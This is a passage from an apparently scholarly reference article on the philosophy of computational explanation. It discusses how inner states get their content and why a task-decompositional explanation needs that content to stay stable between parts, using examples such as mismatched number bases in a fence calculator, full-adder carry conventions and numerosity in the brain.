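For arithmetic, Egan grants Ramsey what he needs. On her view, to describe a mechanism as computing a function just is to treat its inputs and outputs as representing the function's arguments and values. She and Ramsey may still disagree about reaching, where the sub-tasks seem to be about a hand and a cup. Egan holds that the mathematics, together with general facts about the person's normal environment, is strictly speaking enough to explain the person's success. These facts would have to include some connection between the first vector and the hand's location, because otherwise subtracting vectors would have nothing to do with reaching. But a theory that includes this connection already relates an inner state to the hand and uses the relation to explain the person's success, which is most of what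 people want from content. The remaining disagreement is about whether there is one correct content, not whether the explanation can leave content out.

Egan's distinction is harder to apply to sub-systems whose tasks are not mathematical. She counts the representation of noun phrases as gloss. A program that analyses sentences may have a part that finds noun phrases. If we remove the gloss, we no longer have a part with that task. We have a part that computes some function on numbers or symbols, and it isn't clear why computing that function should be a step in analysing a sentence.

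The box is a problem even for mathematical content. Egan's definition of an adder is close to Cummins's and requires only a suitable mapping from physical states to numbers. The box adds under one mapping and multiplies powers of two under another, so it computes both functions. Egan says that theorists describe mechanisms using a toolbox of functions they already understand well, and they would presumably choose addition. But she admits that this is a practical reason, like the reasons that favour one gloss over another. If so, mathematical content seems to differ from cognitive content less than she suggests.

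### Whether contents need someone to understand them

Other critics accept that explanations mention contents but deny that the machine has them. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has instructions for matching Chinese characters by their shape. People outside pass in questions, and the man passes back sensible answers. Searle argued that the characters mean nothing to the man or to the room as a whole. He argued that a computer's symbols likewise mean nothing to the computer, and that any meaning they have comes from its programmers and users.

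A common reply is to connect the room to the world, for instance by putting the program in a robot with cameras, so that its symbols respond to what they are about. In *Representation in classical computational theories*, Ramsey argues that Searle, Stich and most of their opponents wrongly assume that a computational symbol must resemble a belief to be a representation. Cummins rejected the same assumption in *Interpretational Semantics*, which holds that calculators represent numbers without having beliefs or desires.

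Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez raised a more specific objection to interior input-output representations in a 2009 article in *Minds and Machines*. To meet the job description challenge, a theory must not presuppose a cognitive agent, meaning somebody who already thinks and understands. They argued that Ramsey's account of sub-tasks does presuppose one. Ramsey had said that adding is a natural part of multiplying. In their view, addition and multiplication are the operations they are because of what people do when they calculate, so the relation between them isn't natural in the sense Ramsey needs. They added that anyone who ignores those people has only assumed that the theory meets the challenge.

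They also doubted that other tasks have natural parts. Different people may recognise faces by different steps, and the same person may use different steps on different days, so there may be no equivalent of the adder to find. This is a reasonable worry about how often task-decompositional explanations are true, but less of a worry about what they involve. If two people recognise faces in different ways, they need two explanations, and each could still cite sub-systems that convert representations.

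Their other argument uses maps. Ramsey allowed that numerical computations might all be simulations of mathematical functions, in which case interior input-output representations would be a special case of inner models and would share any problems those have. To show that inner models need no agent, Ramsey had described two driverless cars on a winding, walled track. One has rods on its bumper, and when a wall pushes in a rod, a motor steers the car away. The other has a rudder that runs in a groove shaped like the track. Neither car has a mind, but Ramsey held that the groove stands in for the track, while the rods are mere switches.

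Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez replied that matching the shape of the land is not what makes something a map. If somebody cut a map into squares and rearranged them according to a secret code, it would no longer match the land in any simple way, but a spy who knew the code could still use it to get around. They think ordinary maps also depend on their users, because people have to learn to read maps, and without that practice nothing would count as a map fitting the land. They took the idea from Wittgenstein, who argued that a mental picture does not determine how it is to be applied.

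The argument about arithmetic seems weak. People decided what the word "multiplication" means, but 4 + 4 + 4 would equal 4 × 3 even if nobody ever calculated it. Similarly, people decided how much a litre is, but a tank in an abandoned house can still hold fifty litres. The point about maps is stronger, because it concerns what makes a state stand for one thing rather than another. The box has the same problem, since its wiring fits two interpretations equally well, and it would be natural to think that only a user could choose between them.

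If the critics are right that interior contents depend on people, Ramsey has not met his own challenge. His claim about explanation is unaffected, because it concerns only how someone who cites an adder has to describe it. Ramsey considered the suggestion that such contents are merely useful fictions and rejected it as counter-intuitive. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez denied that their view implies this, since they accept that people really represent things. They concluded only that representation has no place in theories that explain a person's abilities by processes below the level of the person. That would remove representation from most of cognitive science, including explanations of how people multiply.

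### Cummins on cheap contents

If the explanation does need interior contents, something should make one assignment of contents better than another. Cummins required only that the machine's transitions match a function under some interpretation, and he accepted in *Interpretational Semantics* that many assignments meet this requirement.

Cummins did not allow just any interpretation, because otherwise every adding machine would also count as multiplying. Suppose we try to interpret an adding machine's display as giving products. The machine shows "4" both when we enter 2 and 2 and when we enter 1 and 3, so "4" would have to stand for four in the first case and three in the second. We can maintain this interpretation only by ignoring the display and working out the products ourselves. Cummins therefore required interpretations to be *direct*, meaning that the machine does the computing and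 the interpretation is fairly trivial. He admitted that he could not define directness. A machine that adds in base 3 is hard for most people to read, but he was not willing to say that it doesn't add.

The interpretation on which the numeral *n* stands for 2ⁿ does not have this problem, because nobody has to know the inputs to read the answer. Entering 2 and 2 now means multiplying 4 by 4, and entering 1 and 3 means multiplying 2 by 8. Both products are 16, and "4" stands for 16 both times. The interpretation also takes little calculation, because in binary notation 2ⁿ is a 1 followed by *n* zeros. So it seems Cummins should say that the box adds and that it also multiplies powers of two. This would not have troubled him, because he held that a state represents something only relative to a function that the machine simulates. On his view, there is no further fact about whether the state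 really represents *n* or 2ⁿ. An explanation of how the box adds uses the first interpretation, and is not undermined by the existence of the second.

Cummins was less comfortable with an interpretation that matches the usual one except that "5" stands for Richard Nixon, with the function changed so that it gives Nixon for 2 and 3. He thought it obvious that calculators don't represent Nixon. He suggested that only a function contrived for the purpose connects "5" with Nixon, but admitted that he had no general account of which functions are contrived.

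Cummins argued that the rest of the machine would not settle how to interpret the box. If another part uses the box's output, the two parts together perform a larger computation, which must also make sense under an interpretation. This excludes some interpretations, but others will remain. The multiplying machine supports his argument. Suppose the patterns in the first store and the accumulator stand for powers of two, while the counter keeps its usual contents. Someone who enters 0100 and 0011 has now entered 16 and 3. The accumulator starts at 0000, which stands for 1, and then goes through 16 and 256 to 4096, which is 16 × 16 × 16. On this interpretation, the machine raises a number to a power by repeated multiplication. The explanation has the same structure as before, except that the part interpreted as an adder is now interpreted as a multiplier.

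Cummins also doubted that looking outside the machine would help us choose between interpretations. Some philosophers choose by which content helped the system or its ancestors to succeed. But how well a robot picks up rubbish depends on its physical structure, which is the same under either of two matching interpretations. He thought that natural selection gave no basis for choosing between them either.

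### Shea on the relations a system exploits

Shea offers a theory of the kind that Cummins thought would not work. He begins with the tasks a system performs. These are outcomes it brings about reliably in varied circumstances, and has come to bring about because they were useful, for example through natural selection or learning from feedback. He then asks how the system performs them. Usually its inner states stand in some relation to the world that makes them useful guides. A state might correlate with a condition, as a cell's activity might correlate with motion to the left. Or the relations among a set of states might correspond to relations among things, as the relations among certain cells in a rat's hippocampus correspond to the layout of places the rat has explored. A state's content comes from the relation that directly explains how the system succeeds.

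Suppose the box is inside a robot that labels parcels on two shelves. A camera sets one dial to the number of parcels on the left shelf and the other to the number on the right, and the robot fetches as many labels as the display shows. Engineers trained it by rewarding it when every parcel got one label. When one shelf holds three parcels and the other holds four, the robot fetches seven labels. It succeeds because the numeral on each dial correlates with the number of parcels on a shelf. The numerals may also correlate with the parcels' weight, but weight helps explain the robot's success only because heavier shelves tend to hold more parcels. So 7 stands for seven parcels, and the box is an adder. We could still interpret 7 as standing for 128, but the number 128 plays no part in explaining the robot's success.

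This partly answers Cummins. He was right that both interpretations describe the same physical structure and that the structure does the causing. But Shea chooses between them by what explains the success, and that explanation also depends on the relations between the structure and the parcels.

The same box could be a multiplier elsewhere. Imagine it in a laboratory instrument that keeps a bacterial culture from becoming too dense. One dial shows 3 when the culture has grown eightfold during the day, the other shows 4 when it has grown sixteenfold overnight, and the display shows 7. The instrument responds to a 7 by mixing one part of the culture with 127 parts of fresh liquid, which offsets the 128-fold growth. The numerals correlate with growth factors, and the instrument succeeds because the factor the display stands for is the product of the factors the dials stand for.

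But a culture has grown eightfold exactly when it has doubled three times, so the 3 also correlates perfectly with three doublings. On that interpretation, the box adds doublings. How the instrument uses the display may help to decide between the interpretations. If it replaced half of the culture with fresh liquid seven times, each replacement would undo one doubling, and it would be natural to say that the box adds. When it dilutes the culture in one go, multiplying seems the better description, though one could insist that a later part converts a number of doublings into an amount of liquid. Shea's theory clearly distinguishes seven parcels from 128 parcels, but I don't see that it always distinguishes two descriptions of the same condition. In this case, the two descriptions disagree about whether the box adds or multiplies.

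The theory also applies less clearly to numbers themselves. A state can correlate with a count of parcels as the count rises and falls, but nothing can correlate in that way with the number seven, which never changes. Shea describes Babbage's difference engine as manipulating representations of numbers, but people built the engine and read its results, and he developed his theory for mental representations, whose meaning can't come from an outside interpreter. If a box with the same wiring came together by accident and nobody used it, it would have no task to perform, and by Shea's standards its states would presumably represent nothing, though Cummins would still count it as an adder.

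## Content stability and what a change of content does to the explanation

A task-decompositional explanation relies on an inner state's content twice, whatever gives the state that content. In the multiplying machine, the pattern 1000 stands for eight as the adder's output in the second round, and it must still stand for eight as the adder's input in the third. If it stood for something else in the third round, the adder might still add correctly, but it would add four to the wrong number.

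A representational vehicle has stable content if it stands for the same thing for the sub-system that produces it and the sub-system that uses it, in every case the explanation covers.

### Conversion, recoding and content change

Consider a machine that works out how much fence a rectangular field needs. Someone enters the lengths of two adjacent sides, each a whole number of metres from 1 to 7. An adder adds them, a doubler doubles the sum, and a display shows the result. For a field of 7 metres by 5, the sum is twelve and the answer should be twenty-four. (From here on, numerals in quotation marks are vehicles and number words are contents.)

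Suppose two engineers built the parts without consulting each other. The adder writes in base eight, so it writes twelve as "14", for one eight and four ones. The doubler works in base ten. Given "14", it produces "28", whereas a base-eight doubler would produce "30". The display shows "28", and the farmer buys four metres of fence too many.

Suppose the adder produces numerals in base eight and the doubler reads them in base ten. The numeral "14" then stands for twelve where the adder produces it and for fourteen where the doubler uses it. This is a content change, since the numeral does not change and no part has the task of turning twelve into fourteen. Doubling is a conversion. If the doubler receives "12" in base ten and produces "24", the content goes from twelve to twenty-four because doubling is that part's task. An engineer could repair the machine by adding a part that turns base-eight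 numerals into base-ten ones. Given "14", this part would produce "12". This is recoding, since the vehicle is different but still stands for twelve.

Content stability allows the parts of a system to use different notations. The doubler could write its output in Roman numerals if the display could show them. A vehicle can also have different contents for different parts, as long as it never passes between them. For example, "9" has no meaning in base eight, but the adder never writes it, so it doesn't matter what the doubler would do with it.

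### How the sub-tasks combine

Several authors have stated something close to this condition. Haugeland requires an explanation of an information-processing system to keep to one interpretation throughout, and Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, describes one function as simulating another "under a fixed interpretation". Shea describes thinking as processing representations in ways that respect their contents. *Computationalism* (Dietrich 1990) comes closest. It examines what follows from the hypothesis that cognition consists in computing functions. On its account, we explain how a system computes a function by finding simpler functions that yield it when applied in order. A single interpretation must match the system's successive states with the inputs and outputs of these functions, and each intermediate state must be the output of one function and the input of the next. Dietrich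 credits most of the account to Haugeland and Cummins.

Dietrich also gives a looser, informal summary, in which each simpler function has its own interpretation of the states where it begins and ends, so two neighbouring functions could have different interpretations of the same state. The formal version excludes this by using one interpretation for all the states. The derivation below, which is this reference's own reconstruction, gives every part separate interpretations to show what the system does when they differ.

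Suppose part 1 turns each vehicle *v* that it receives into another vehicle, *g*₁(*v*). Let In₁ be the interpretation of what part 1 receives and Out₁ the interpretation of what it produces. Part 1 performs its sub-task *f*₁ if, for every *v*,

Out₁(*g*₁(*v*)) = *f*₁(In₁(*v*)).

For the adder, *v* might be the key presses "7" and "5", in which case *g*₁(*v*) is "14". Both sides of the equation are then twelve. Part 2 receives the vehicle *w* that part 1 has produced, and performs its own sub-task *f*₂ if

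Out₂(*g*₂(*w*)) = *f*₂(In₂(*w*)).

According to the decomposition, the system applies *f*₁ to what its inputs stand for and then applies *f*₂ to the result. So its final output should stand for *f*₂(*f*₁(In₁(*v*))), which by the first equation equals *f*₂(Out₁(*w*)). By the second equation, what the output actually stands for is *f*₂(In₂(*w*)). The two are bound to be equal if

In₂(*w*) = Out₁(*w*)

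for every vehicle *w* that passes between the parts. This is content stability written as an equation.

Now suppose the two interpretations differ by a function *h*, so that In₂(*w*) = *h*(Out₁(*w*)). The final output then stands for

*f*₂(*h*(*f*₁(In₁(*v*)))).

In the fence machine, *h* takes a number, writes it in base eight and reads the digits in base ten. It leaves numbers below eight unchanged and adds two to any number from eight to fifteen. So for sides of 7 and 5, the machine gives 2 × *h*(12) = 2 × 14 = 28. The machine as a whole adds, applies *h* and doubles, but it has no part that applies *h*.

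Nothing else has to ensure that part 2 acts on what part 1 produces. Cummins makes this point about computer programs. If the result of one step is the input to the next, performing the first step brings about the second, so nothing else has to put them in order. But this causal connection guarantees only that the same vehicle reaches the next step, not that it still has the same content.

The equation has an exception, because some sub-tasks give the same result for different numbers. Suppose we replace the doubler with a part that tests whether a number is even. Given "14", it answers yes, which is correct for both twelve and fourteen. Its answer is always correct for the sum, because the last digit of a numeral shows whether the number is even in both base eight and base ten. So the system can give correct answers without content stability if *f*₂ happens to give the same result despite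 the difference that *h* makes. But the second part still tests a number other than the sum, so an explanation of the machine's success has to add that this number is even whenever the sum is.

When a part uses its own earlier output, its output interpretation has to agree with its input interpretation. Suppose the multiplying machine used numerals instead of voltages, and its adder wrote in base eight but read in base ten. To multiply 4 by 3, it would add 4 to 0 and write "4", then add 4 to 4 and write "10". In the third round it would read "10" as ten, add four and write "16", which is fourteen in base eight, although the correct answer is twelve. The error grows with further rounds, so 4 times 4 comes out as twenty and 4 times 5 as twenty-eight.

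The equation that explained why the machine multiplies, *a* + *m* × *c* = *m* × *n*, now fails between rounds. After the second round, the accumulator shows "10" and one addition remains. The left side is 8 + 4 × 1 = 12 if *a* is eight, but 10 + 4 × 1 = 14 if *a* is ten. The original argument used the same letter for what the accumulator stands for at the end of one round and at the start of the next, which was justified only because the content was stable.

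### Right answers by the wrong steps

An engineer who doesn't know about the two bases might notice only that the fence machine gives wrong answers. Of the 49 ways to enter the sides, 21 have a sum below eight and the display is right. In the other 28, the display shows four too many. Suppose the engineer works out all the perimeters by hand and adds a look-up table between the doubler and the display. The table has 13 entries, one for each possible sum. Some of the results follow.

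| Sides | Adder writes | Doubler takes this as | Doubler produces | Look-up table gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | "5" (five) | five | "10" | "10" |
| 4 and 4 | "10" (eight) | ten | "20" | "16" |
| 7 and 5 | "14" (twelve) | fourteen | "28" | "24" |
| 7 and 7 | "16" (fourteen) | sixteen | "32" | "28" |

The display is now right for every field. The first part still adds, since it writes a numeral that stands for the sum in its own code. But to get the perimeter of the 7 by 5 field, the machine doubles fourteen, a number that has nothing to do with the field, instead of the sum, twelve. An entry in the table then replaces twenty-eight with twenty-four. The first part's adding was supposed to explain the answer because a second part would double the sum, but no part doubles the sum when it is eight or more.

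Correcting the original fault shows this. If the engineer installs an adder that writes in base ten, the second part does double the sum. For the 7 by 5 field, the adder writes "12" and the doubler produces "24". But the table then turns "24" into "20", because that entry corrects the answer for a sum of ten. So the machine's success depends on the mismatch between its parts, which the explanation in terms of adding and doubling omits.

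Dietrich raises a similar problem about two devices that output products. One adds repeatedly, and the other looks up each product in a stored table. According to Dietrich, only the first is a multiplier, because the second doesn't carry out a procedure for multiplying. To build the second device, someone must already have a way to multiply. He makes an exception if nobody can open the devices and they match in every other respect, including the time they take and the heat they give off. His view seems strict, since a device that gives the right product for every pair of numbers it accepts arguably does multiply them. But Dietrich is right that the stored table doesn't divide multiplication into simpler tasks. The same is true of the last part of the fence machine, whose entries are correct because an engineer worked out the perimeters beforehand.

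### Errors without content changes

Many wrong answers occur without a change of content. Suppose both parts of the fence machine work in base ten, but a worn component makes the adder write "13" for 7 and 5. The doubler then produces "26". The content is stable because "13" stands for thirteen in both parts, so the usual explanation accounts for the mistake: the adder got the sum wrong, and the doubler correctly doubled the wrong sum. A loose wire that turned "12" into "13" on its way to the doubler would also cause an error without a change of content, because it would replace the vehicle without changing the code.

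An engineer can find faults like these by comparing what each part does with what it should do. In the machine with two bases, this comparison reveals no fault, because the adder and the doubler each work correctly in their own code. Rebuilding either one could repair the machine. Cummins observed that failures of representation are often like this. When a program doesn't work, nothing may be obviously at fault, and it can be hard to say whether to change its data structures or the processes that operate on them.

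Cummins also treated representation as a matter of degree. His example is Galileo's use of geometrical figures to represent the motion of falling bodies. The relations among the figures match those among times, speeds and distances quite well, but not perfectly, and Cummins was content to say that the figures misrepresent the motion slightly. One might similarly say that the numerals in the fence machine represent sums imperfectly to the doubler, since they are right in 21 of 49 cases. This seems a fair way to judge a model whose errors stay small. It is less helpful when a system's parts repeatedly use each other's results, because errors can then grow, as they do in the multiplying machine.

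### Between parts, across inputs, across tasks and over time

Stability between parts concerns a single occasion on which one part passes a vehicle to another. When someone enters 3 and 2 into the fence machine, the adder writes "5", which means five in both bases. With or without the look-up table, the machine found the perimeter on that occasion by adding the sides and doubling the sum, and this explains that one answer.

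An explanation of an ability needs content to be stable between parts for every input in the range it claims to cover. The fence machine has this stability only for sums below eight. An explanation restricted to small fields would be true, and might be all that a farmer with small fields wants to know. But it would not support the generalisation that the machine finds perimeters by adding and doubling, and it would give no reason to trust the display for a larger field.

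Content can be stable within each task and still vary across tasks. Suppose the machine has a switch that sets all its parts to base eight for calculating fences and to base ten for calculating posts. Because the parts always use the same base as one another, we can explain each task by dividing it among them. But "14" stands for twelve when the machine is calculating fences and for fourteen when it is calculating posts, so someone who has worked out the code from the first task can't use it to explain the second. If the code were the same in both, a discovery about what one state stands for would apply to every task in which the machine uses that state. Where the variation follows a rule, as it does here, an explanation can state the rule.

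A code can also change over time. If the manufacturer converts every part of the machine from base eight to base ten on the first of January, an explanation from December will still divide the task correctly, but it will be wrong about what the numerals stand for. Stability over time lets us use last year's findings about a state's content this year, but an explanation of how the machine answered a single question in December doesn't need it.

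The exception is a machine with a memory. Suppose it stores "14" as a sum in December, the content of its numerals then changes, and it doubles the stored "14" in January. The numeral has one content for the part that produced it and another for the part that uses it, even though at every moment numerals had the same content for both parts. Stability between parts therefore requires a stored state to keep the same content for as long as it is stored.

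### Assigning the difference to a part

One could object that *h* does belong to a part. We could say the doubler receives twelve, written "14", and that its task is to apply *h* and then double. Or we could say the adder's task is to add and then apply *h*. Either description fits everything the machine does, because the formula *f*₂(*h*(*f*₁(*x*))) doesn't determine where one part's work ends and the next part's begins.

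Psychologists met a general form of this problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people remember what they see in the form of pictures or in a form more like descriptions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that the way people behave could not settle the matter. Behaviour depends on representations together with the processes that operate on them, so a theorist can make up for a different representation by choosing a different process. Suppose *T* is a process that operates on pictures, and *f* translates pictures into descriptions. Then the process

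*T*\* = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹

does the same job for descriptions. It translates a description into a picture, applies *T*, and translates the result back.

Anderson applied this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, the brain stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares the result with a stored letter. In a description theory, the brain stores a list of the letter's lines, with their lengths and angles. Using the formula, we could imitate each turn by converting the list into a grid, turning the grid a little, and converting it back. A process could also just change the angles in the list that record the letter's orientation, since turning a letter changes nothing else. Anderson concluded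 that a complicated formula for a process doesn't show that the process is complicated.

The doubler, likewise, need not write anything in base eight and read it in base ten to apply *h* and then double. For the sums that occur in the machine, it can get the same result by doubling the sum and adding four if the sum is eight or more. So a description that assigns *h* to the doubler isn't absurd just because *h* sounds contrived.

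Whether the assignment explains anything depends on the evidence for it and on the task. If the engineers opened the doubler and found a circuit that adds four for large numbers, they would have good reason to assign *h* to that part. If the doubler did the same to base-eight numerals typed in directly, that would also support the assignment. Even so, without the look-up table the assignment would not explain how the machine finds perimeters, because the machine doesn't find them. With the table, the assignment does explain the correct answers. The adder adds, the doubler doubles and adds four to the larger results, and the table subtracts the four. This explanation is true, but it is not the original one, and it has an extra step that the machine must later undo. By Ramsey's standard for sub-tasks, adding four metres is hardly part of finding a perimeter.

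Assigning *h* to a part explains nothing if we would have done the same for any *h*. Suppose a fence machine uses base ten throughout, and someone claims that its first part computes the square of the sum, so that "12" stands for 144. The second part then takes the square root and doubles it, which gives 24, and all the machine's answers are still correct. Someone else could claim that the first part computes the cube of the sum and that the second part takes the cube root and doubles it. If we can always redescribe the second part to fit, no answer the machine gives could count against a claim about the first.

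Anderson thought that parsimony and efficiency might help to choose among such theories. He thought decisive physiological evidence would settle the matter, but doubted that anyone would find it soon. For example, damage to one side of the brain can affect tasks with words more than tasks with pictures. This could be because the brain stores words and pictures on different sides, or because it keeps the procedures for handling them on different sides. He thought testing could still rule theories out, since showing that a complete model of representations and processes is false also shows that every equivalent model is false.

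Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. One fallacy Hayes-Roth listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of one theory with those of its rival. The objection is serious when representations leave things out. If a list of lines omits their thickness, nobody can recover the thickness from the list, so the translation can't be reversed. Similarly, one can't describe the first part of the fence machine as computing only whether the sum is even, because no later part could recover the sum from that.

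### Redefining the contents afterwards

The other way to restore agreement is to leave the parts alone and change what we say their states stand for. We could decide that "14" stands for fourteen in the adder as well as the doubler. The content is then stable, but the first part no longer adds, because it gives fourteen for seven and five. In general, replacing Out₁ with In₂ changes the first part's sub-task from *f*₁ to *h* after *f*₁. This amounts to the previous repair and needs the same kind of evidence.

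A cleverer redefinition keeps both sub-tasks. It takes "14" to stand for twelve in both parts, and the doubler's output "28" to stand for twenty-four. The adder then adds, the doubler doubles, and every symbol passed between them has the same content in both. The look-up table becomes a recoder, which turns "28" into "24" without changing the content. On this interpretation, there was never anything wrong with the explanation.

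The difficulty is in the rule that assigns contents to the doubler's output. To find out what "28" stands for, we halve it to get "14", read that in base eight as twelve, and double it to get twenty-four. So we have to do the doubling ourselves to interpret the output, which Cummins ruled out by requiring interpretations to be direct. By the same standard, an adding machine doesn't compute 2π times the sum of two numbers, because we would have to do the multiplying to interpret its output. We could avoid the calculation by listing the contents in a table, but Cummins pointed out that somebody would have had to do it to make the table, and that looking things up is arguably a form of computation too.

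A mathematical result shows how much a machine's computing power can depend on how its states are interpreted. Suppose a machine has two counters and can only add one to a counter, subtract one from it, and test whether it is at zero. If a count of *n* stands for *n*, no program for this machine can compute 2ⁿ from *n*. But if a count of 2ⁿ stands for *n*, the machine can compute every function that any computer can. Whoever encodes the inputs this way has already done a computation that the machine could not.

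However, a much simpler rule also fits the fence machine. A numeral from the doubler stands for its usual number if that is below twenty, and for four less otherwise. This rule involves no doubling and gives the right content in all 13 cases. If the engineers had designed the output code this way, we could reasonably accept the rule and say that the machine adds, doubles and recodes. But they didn't, and the rule doesn't extend beyond the cases it was drawn from. With a larger keypad, someone could enter a field of 9 metres by 7. The adder would write sixteen as "20", and the doubler would produce "40". According to the rule, "40" stands for thirty-six, but twice sixteen is thirty-two.

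Revising contents after watching a machine work is sometimes legitimate. Cummins imagined archaeologists who find an ancient adding machine and don't know how to enter numbers or read the answers. They have to try out interpretations until the machine's behaviour makes sense as addition. If they first assume base ten and later find that base eight fits better, they have learned something about the machine. Their new interpretation is one fixed rule, which they can test by adding numbers they haven't tried before and by checking it against other parts that use the same numerals.

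The archaeologists know from old documents that the machine adds, and look for the contents that fit. The engineers who open the doubler know which code it uses, and look for the sub-task that fits. Either group could find from the machine's behaviour that it is mistaken. If we are free to change the contents and the sub-tasks together whenever an answer comes out wrong, we can keep the claim that the first part adds as long as its output distinguishes one sum from another. We then learn nothing from the claim except that the output makes this distinction.

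## States whose content depends on context

Many systems work well even though the same vehicle stands for different things on different occasions. The digit 3 stands for thirty in "35" and for three in "53", and this doesn't make decimal arithmetic unreliable. So the fact that the numeral "14" had two contents can't by itself explain what went wrong in the fence machine.

### Place value, variables and "here"

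What a digit stands for depends on its column. To add 35 and 28 on paper, we add 5 and 8 in the units column, write 3 and carry 1. The carried 1 stands for ten, so we add it to the 3 of 35 and the 2 of 28 in the tens column and write 6, which stands for sixty. The same table of sums works in every column, because multiplying numbers by ten also multiplies their sum by ten. We rely on the column both when we write a digit and when we read it.

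If a child adding 35 and 28 writes the 35 one column too far to the left, they will add 350 to 28 and get 378. The child wrote the 3 to stand for thirty but added it as three hundred.

Computer programs often reuse a variable, which is a named place in memory. Suppose a shop's program uses a variable called "total" to hold the price of an order and later the weight of the parcel. The pattern for 12 then stands for a price of twelve pounds at one time and a weight of twelve kilograms at another. The part of the program that prints the bill has to read the variable before it changes, or it will print a weight as a price. Programmers can prevent this error by storing a tag beside the value, a second pattern that indicates whether the value is a price or a weight. A part that checks the tag can interpret the value correctly whenever it runs.

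Words such as "here", "now" and "I" also change their content by a rule, which the philosopher David Kaplan called the word's *character*. The character of "here" is roughly that it stands for the place where the speaker is. Suppose someone in Lisbon writes "it is raining here" on a postcard and a friend reads it in Oslo. To work out that "here" stands for Lisbon, the friend has to know both the rule and where the card came from, perhaps from the postmark. The content depends on the context in which the vehicle was produced, which may differ from the user's context.

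### Neighbouring stages with opposite conventions

Computers add binary numbers with a chain of full adders, one for each place, and each stage passes a carry to the next. Unlike a half adder, a full adder adds correctly whichever voltage stands for 1. Engineers express this by saying that its two output functions are *self-dual*, which means that inverting all the inputs inverts the output. If a bar marks inversion, *S* is the sum digit and *C*ₒ is the outgoing carry, then

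*S*(Ā, B̄, C̄) = S̄(*A*, *B*, *C*) and *C*ₒ(Ā, B̄, C̄) = C̄ₒ(*A*, *B*, *C*).

Chip designers use this inverting property to reduce delay. A carry may have to travel through every stage, so the delay grows with the number of places. A simple transistor circuit for the carry produces it in inverted form, and turning it back would add a little delay at each stage. Banerjee's *Lecture 13*, a set of notes on chip design, shows a chain that uses the property by alternating two kinds of stage, even and odd.

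Suppose a chain of four stages adds six (0110) and three (0011), and every stage contains the same circuit. The circuit's carry wire is low if at least two of the three inputs are high, and otherwise high. Its sum wire is low if one or three inputs are high, and otherwise high. In the ones and fours stages, a high voltage stands for 1 on the inputs and a low voltage stands for 1 on the outputs. In the twos and eights stages, it is the other way round. Brackets show the digit each voltage stands for.

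| Stage | First number | Second number | Incoming carry | Outgoing carry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | low (0) | high (1) | low (0) | high (0) | low (1) |
| Twos | low (1) | low (1) | high (0) | high (1) | low (0) |
| Fours | high (1) | low (0) | high (1) | low (1) | high (0) |
| Eights | high (0) | high (0) | low (1) | low (0) | high (1) |

The sum digits, from the eights place to the ones place, are 1001, which is nine. The carry wires from the ones stage to the twos stage and from the twos stage to the fours stage are both high, but the first high voltage stands for 0 and the second for 1. This difference causes no errors because each wire has the same content for the two stages it connects.

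Now suppose someone replaces the twos stage with one that treats a high voltage as 1 on all its inputs, and re-encodes the digits it receives from the two numbers to match. Its outputs still suit the rest of the chain, but the ones stage is unchanged and still uses a high voltage for no carry. The new stage treats that voltage as a carry of 1, so it adds 1, 1 and 1 and produces a sum digit of 1 instead of 0. The chain now gives 1011, or eleven, as the sum of six and three. Most of the chain now follows a single convention, but it no longer adds correctly because the ones and twos stages use opposite conventions for the carry between them.

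Haugeland and Dietrich required an explanation to use one interpretation throughout. The alternating chain meets this requirement only if the interpretation can take into account which wire a voltage is on. Allowing this seems reasonable, since we already take into account which column a digit is in.

Commercial chips also mix conventions, though not always by alternating them. In *Inside the ALU of the 8085 microprocessor*, Shirriff (2013) worked out the circuit that does arithmetic and logic in an Intel chip. The circuit has eight nearly identical slices, each of which adds the digits in one place. The slices pass the carry along in inverted form, so during addition a low voltage on a carry line stands for a carry of 1. The carry lines use a different convention from the main data lines, but they use it in every slice.

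Another part of the same chip uses the carry lines without regard to context. The slices also perform logical operations such as AND and OR, which involve no carries. During these operations, the control circuits hold the carry lines at whatever voltage produces the correct output. But the chip still copies one of the lines into a flag, a stored digit that records whether an addition produced a carry halfway along. As a result, an AND sets the flag and an OR clears it. Shirriff told a reader that this makes no mathematical sense and is a consequence of how the circuit works. A program that treated the flag as evidence of a carry after an AND would be wrong, even though the circuit was working as designed.

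### One signal with two users

Several parts of an animal may use one signal at the same time. Shea discusses a worm, *C. elegans*, that makes a balancing movement when it senses pressure at its front end. This reflex would get in the way when the worm pushes itself forward, so the motor signal that drives it forward also cancels the reflex. For the motor system, the signal is an instruction to move forward, while for the balance mechanism it is information that the worm is moving forward under its own power. Shea concludes that one vehicle can have two contents because two parts use it differently. He admits that one could also read both contents as instructions, one to push forward and the other to leave the reflex off.

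An explanation can attribute two contents to the worm's signal from the start, an instruction to move and a report of movement, with each user relying on one of them. Two users taking the same signal differently need not, then, be a failure of content stability. The signal can carry both contents as long as the command reliably leads to movement. If something held the worm still, the signal would still be an instruction to move, but it would be a false report of movement, and it would switch off a reflex that the worm might need.

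Communication between animals can be less cooperative. A firefly's flash indicates to other fireflies where a receptive female is. It also indicates to predators where a small, nutritious insect is, and they exploit this information. An explanation of how fireflies find mates doesn't have to mention what the flash indicates to a predator, because the predator plays no part in that task.

### Constant content in different uses

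Sometimes content only appears to vary. People, including infants, and many animals have a rough sense of number that works for dots, tones, taps and flashes. They tell 5 from 10 more accurately than 5 from 6 or 15 from 20. There is evidence that a region of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, registers all these numbers in a common way. Shea asks whether activity there stands for a number of objects on some occasions and a number of tones on others, or just for a number.

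Shea imagines people who earn money by reporting how many items they have just seen or heard. They report dots by pressing a button that many times, and tones by moving a slider. The same internal register is used for dots and tones, so another state must track which they were, since the response depends on it. Shea argues that the common register represents the number in both cases and that the other state determines how to report it. This explains how people can compare seven tones with five dots, which would be puzzling if the two numbers were in unrelated codes. On this account, the register can also represent seven even if the person never encountered seven items during training, because the activity for seven belongs to the same series as the activity for six and eight.

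One could describe place value in the same way, by saying that the 3 in "35" always stands for three, rather than thirty, and that its column indicates what it counts. Arithmetic on paper gives little reason to prefer either description. With the sense of number, there is reason to prefer a content that stays the same across contexts, because it explains how people compare numbers between them.

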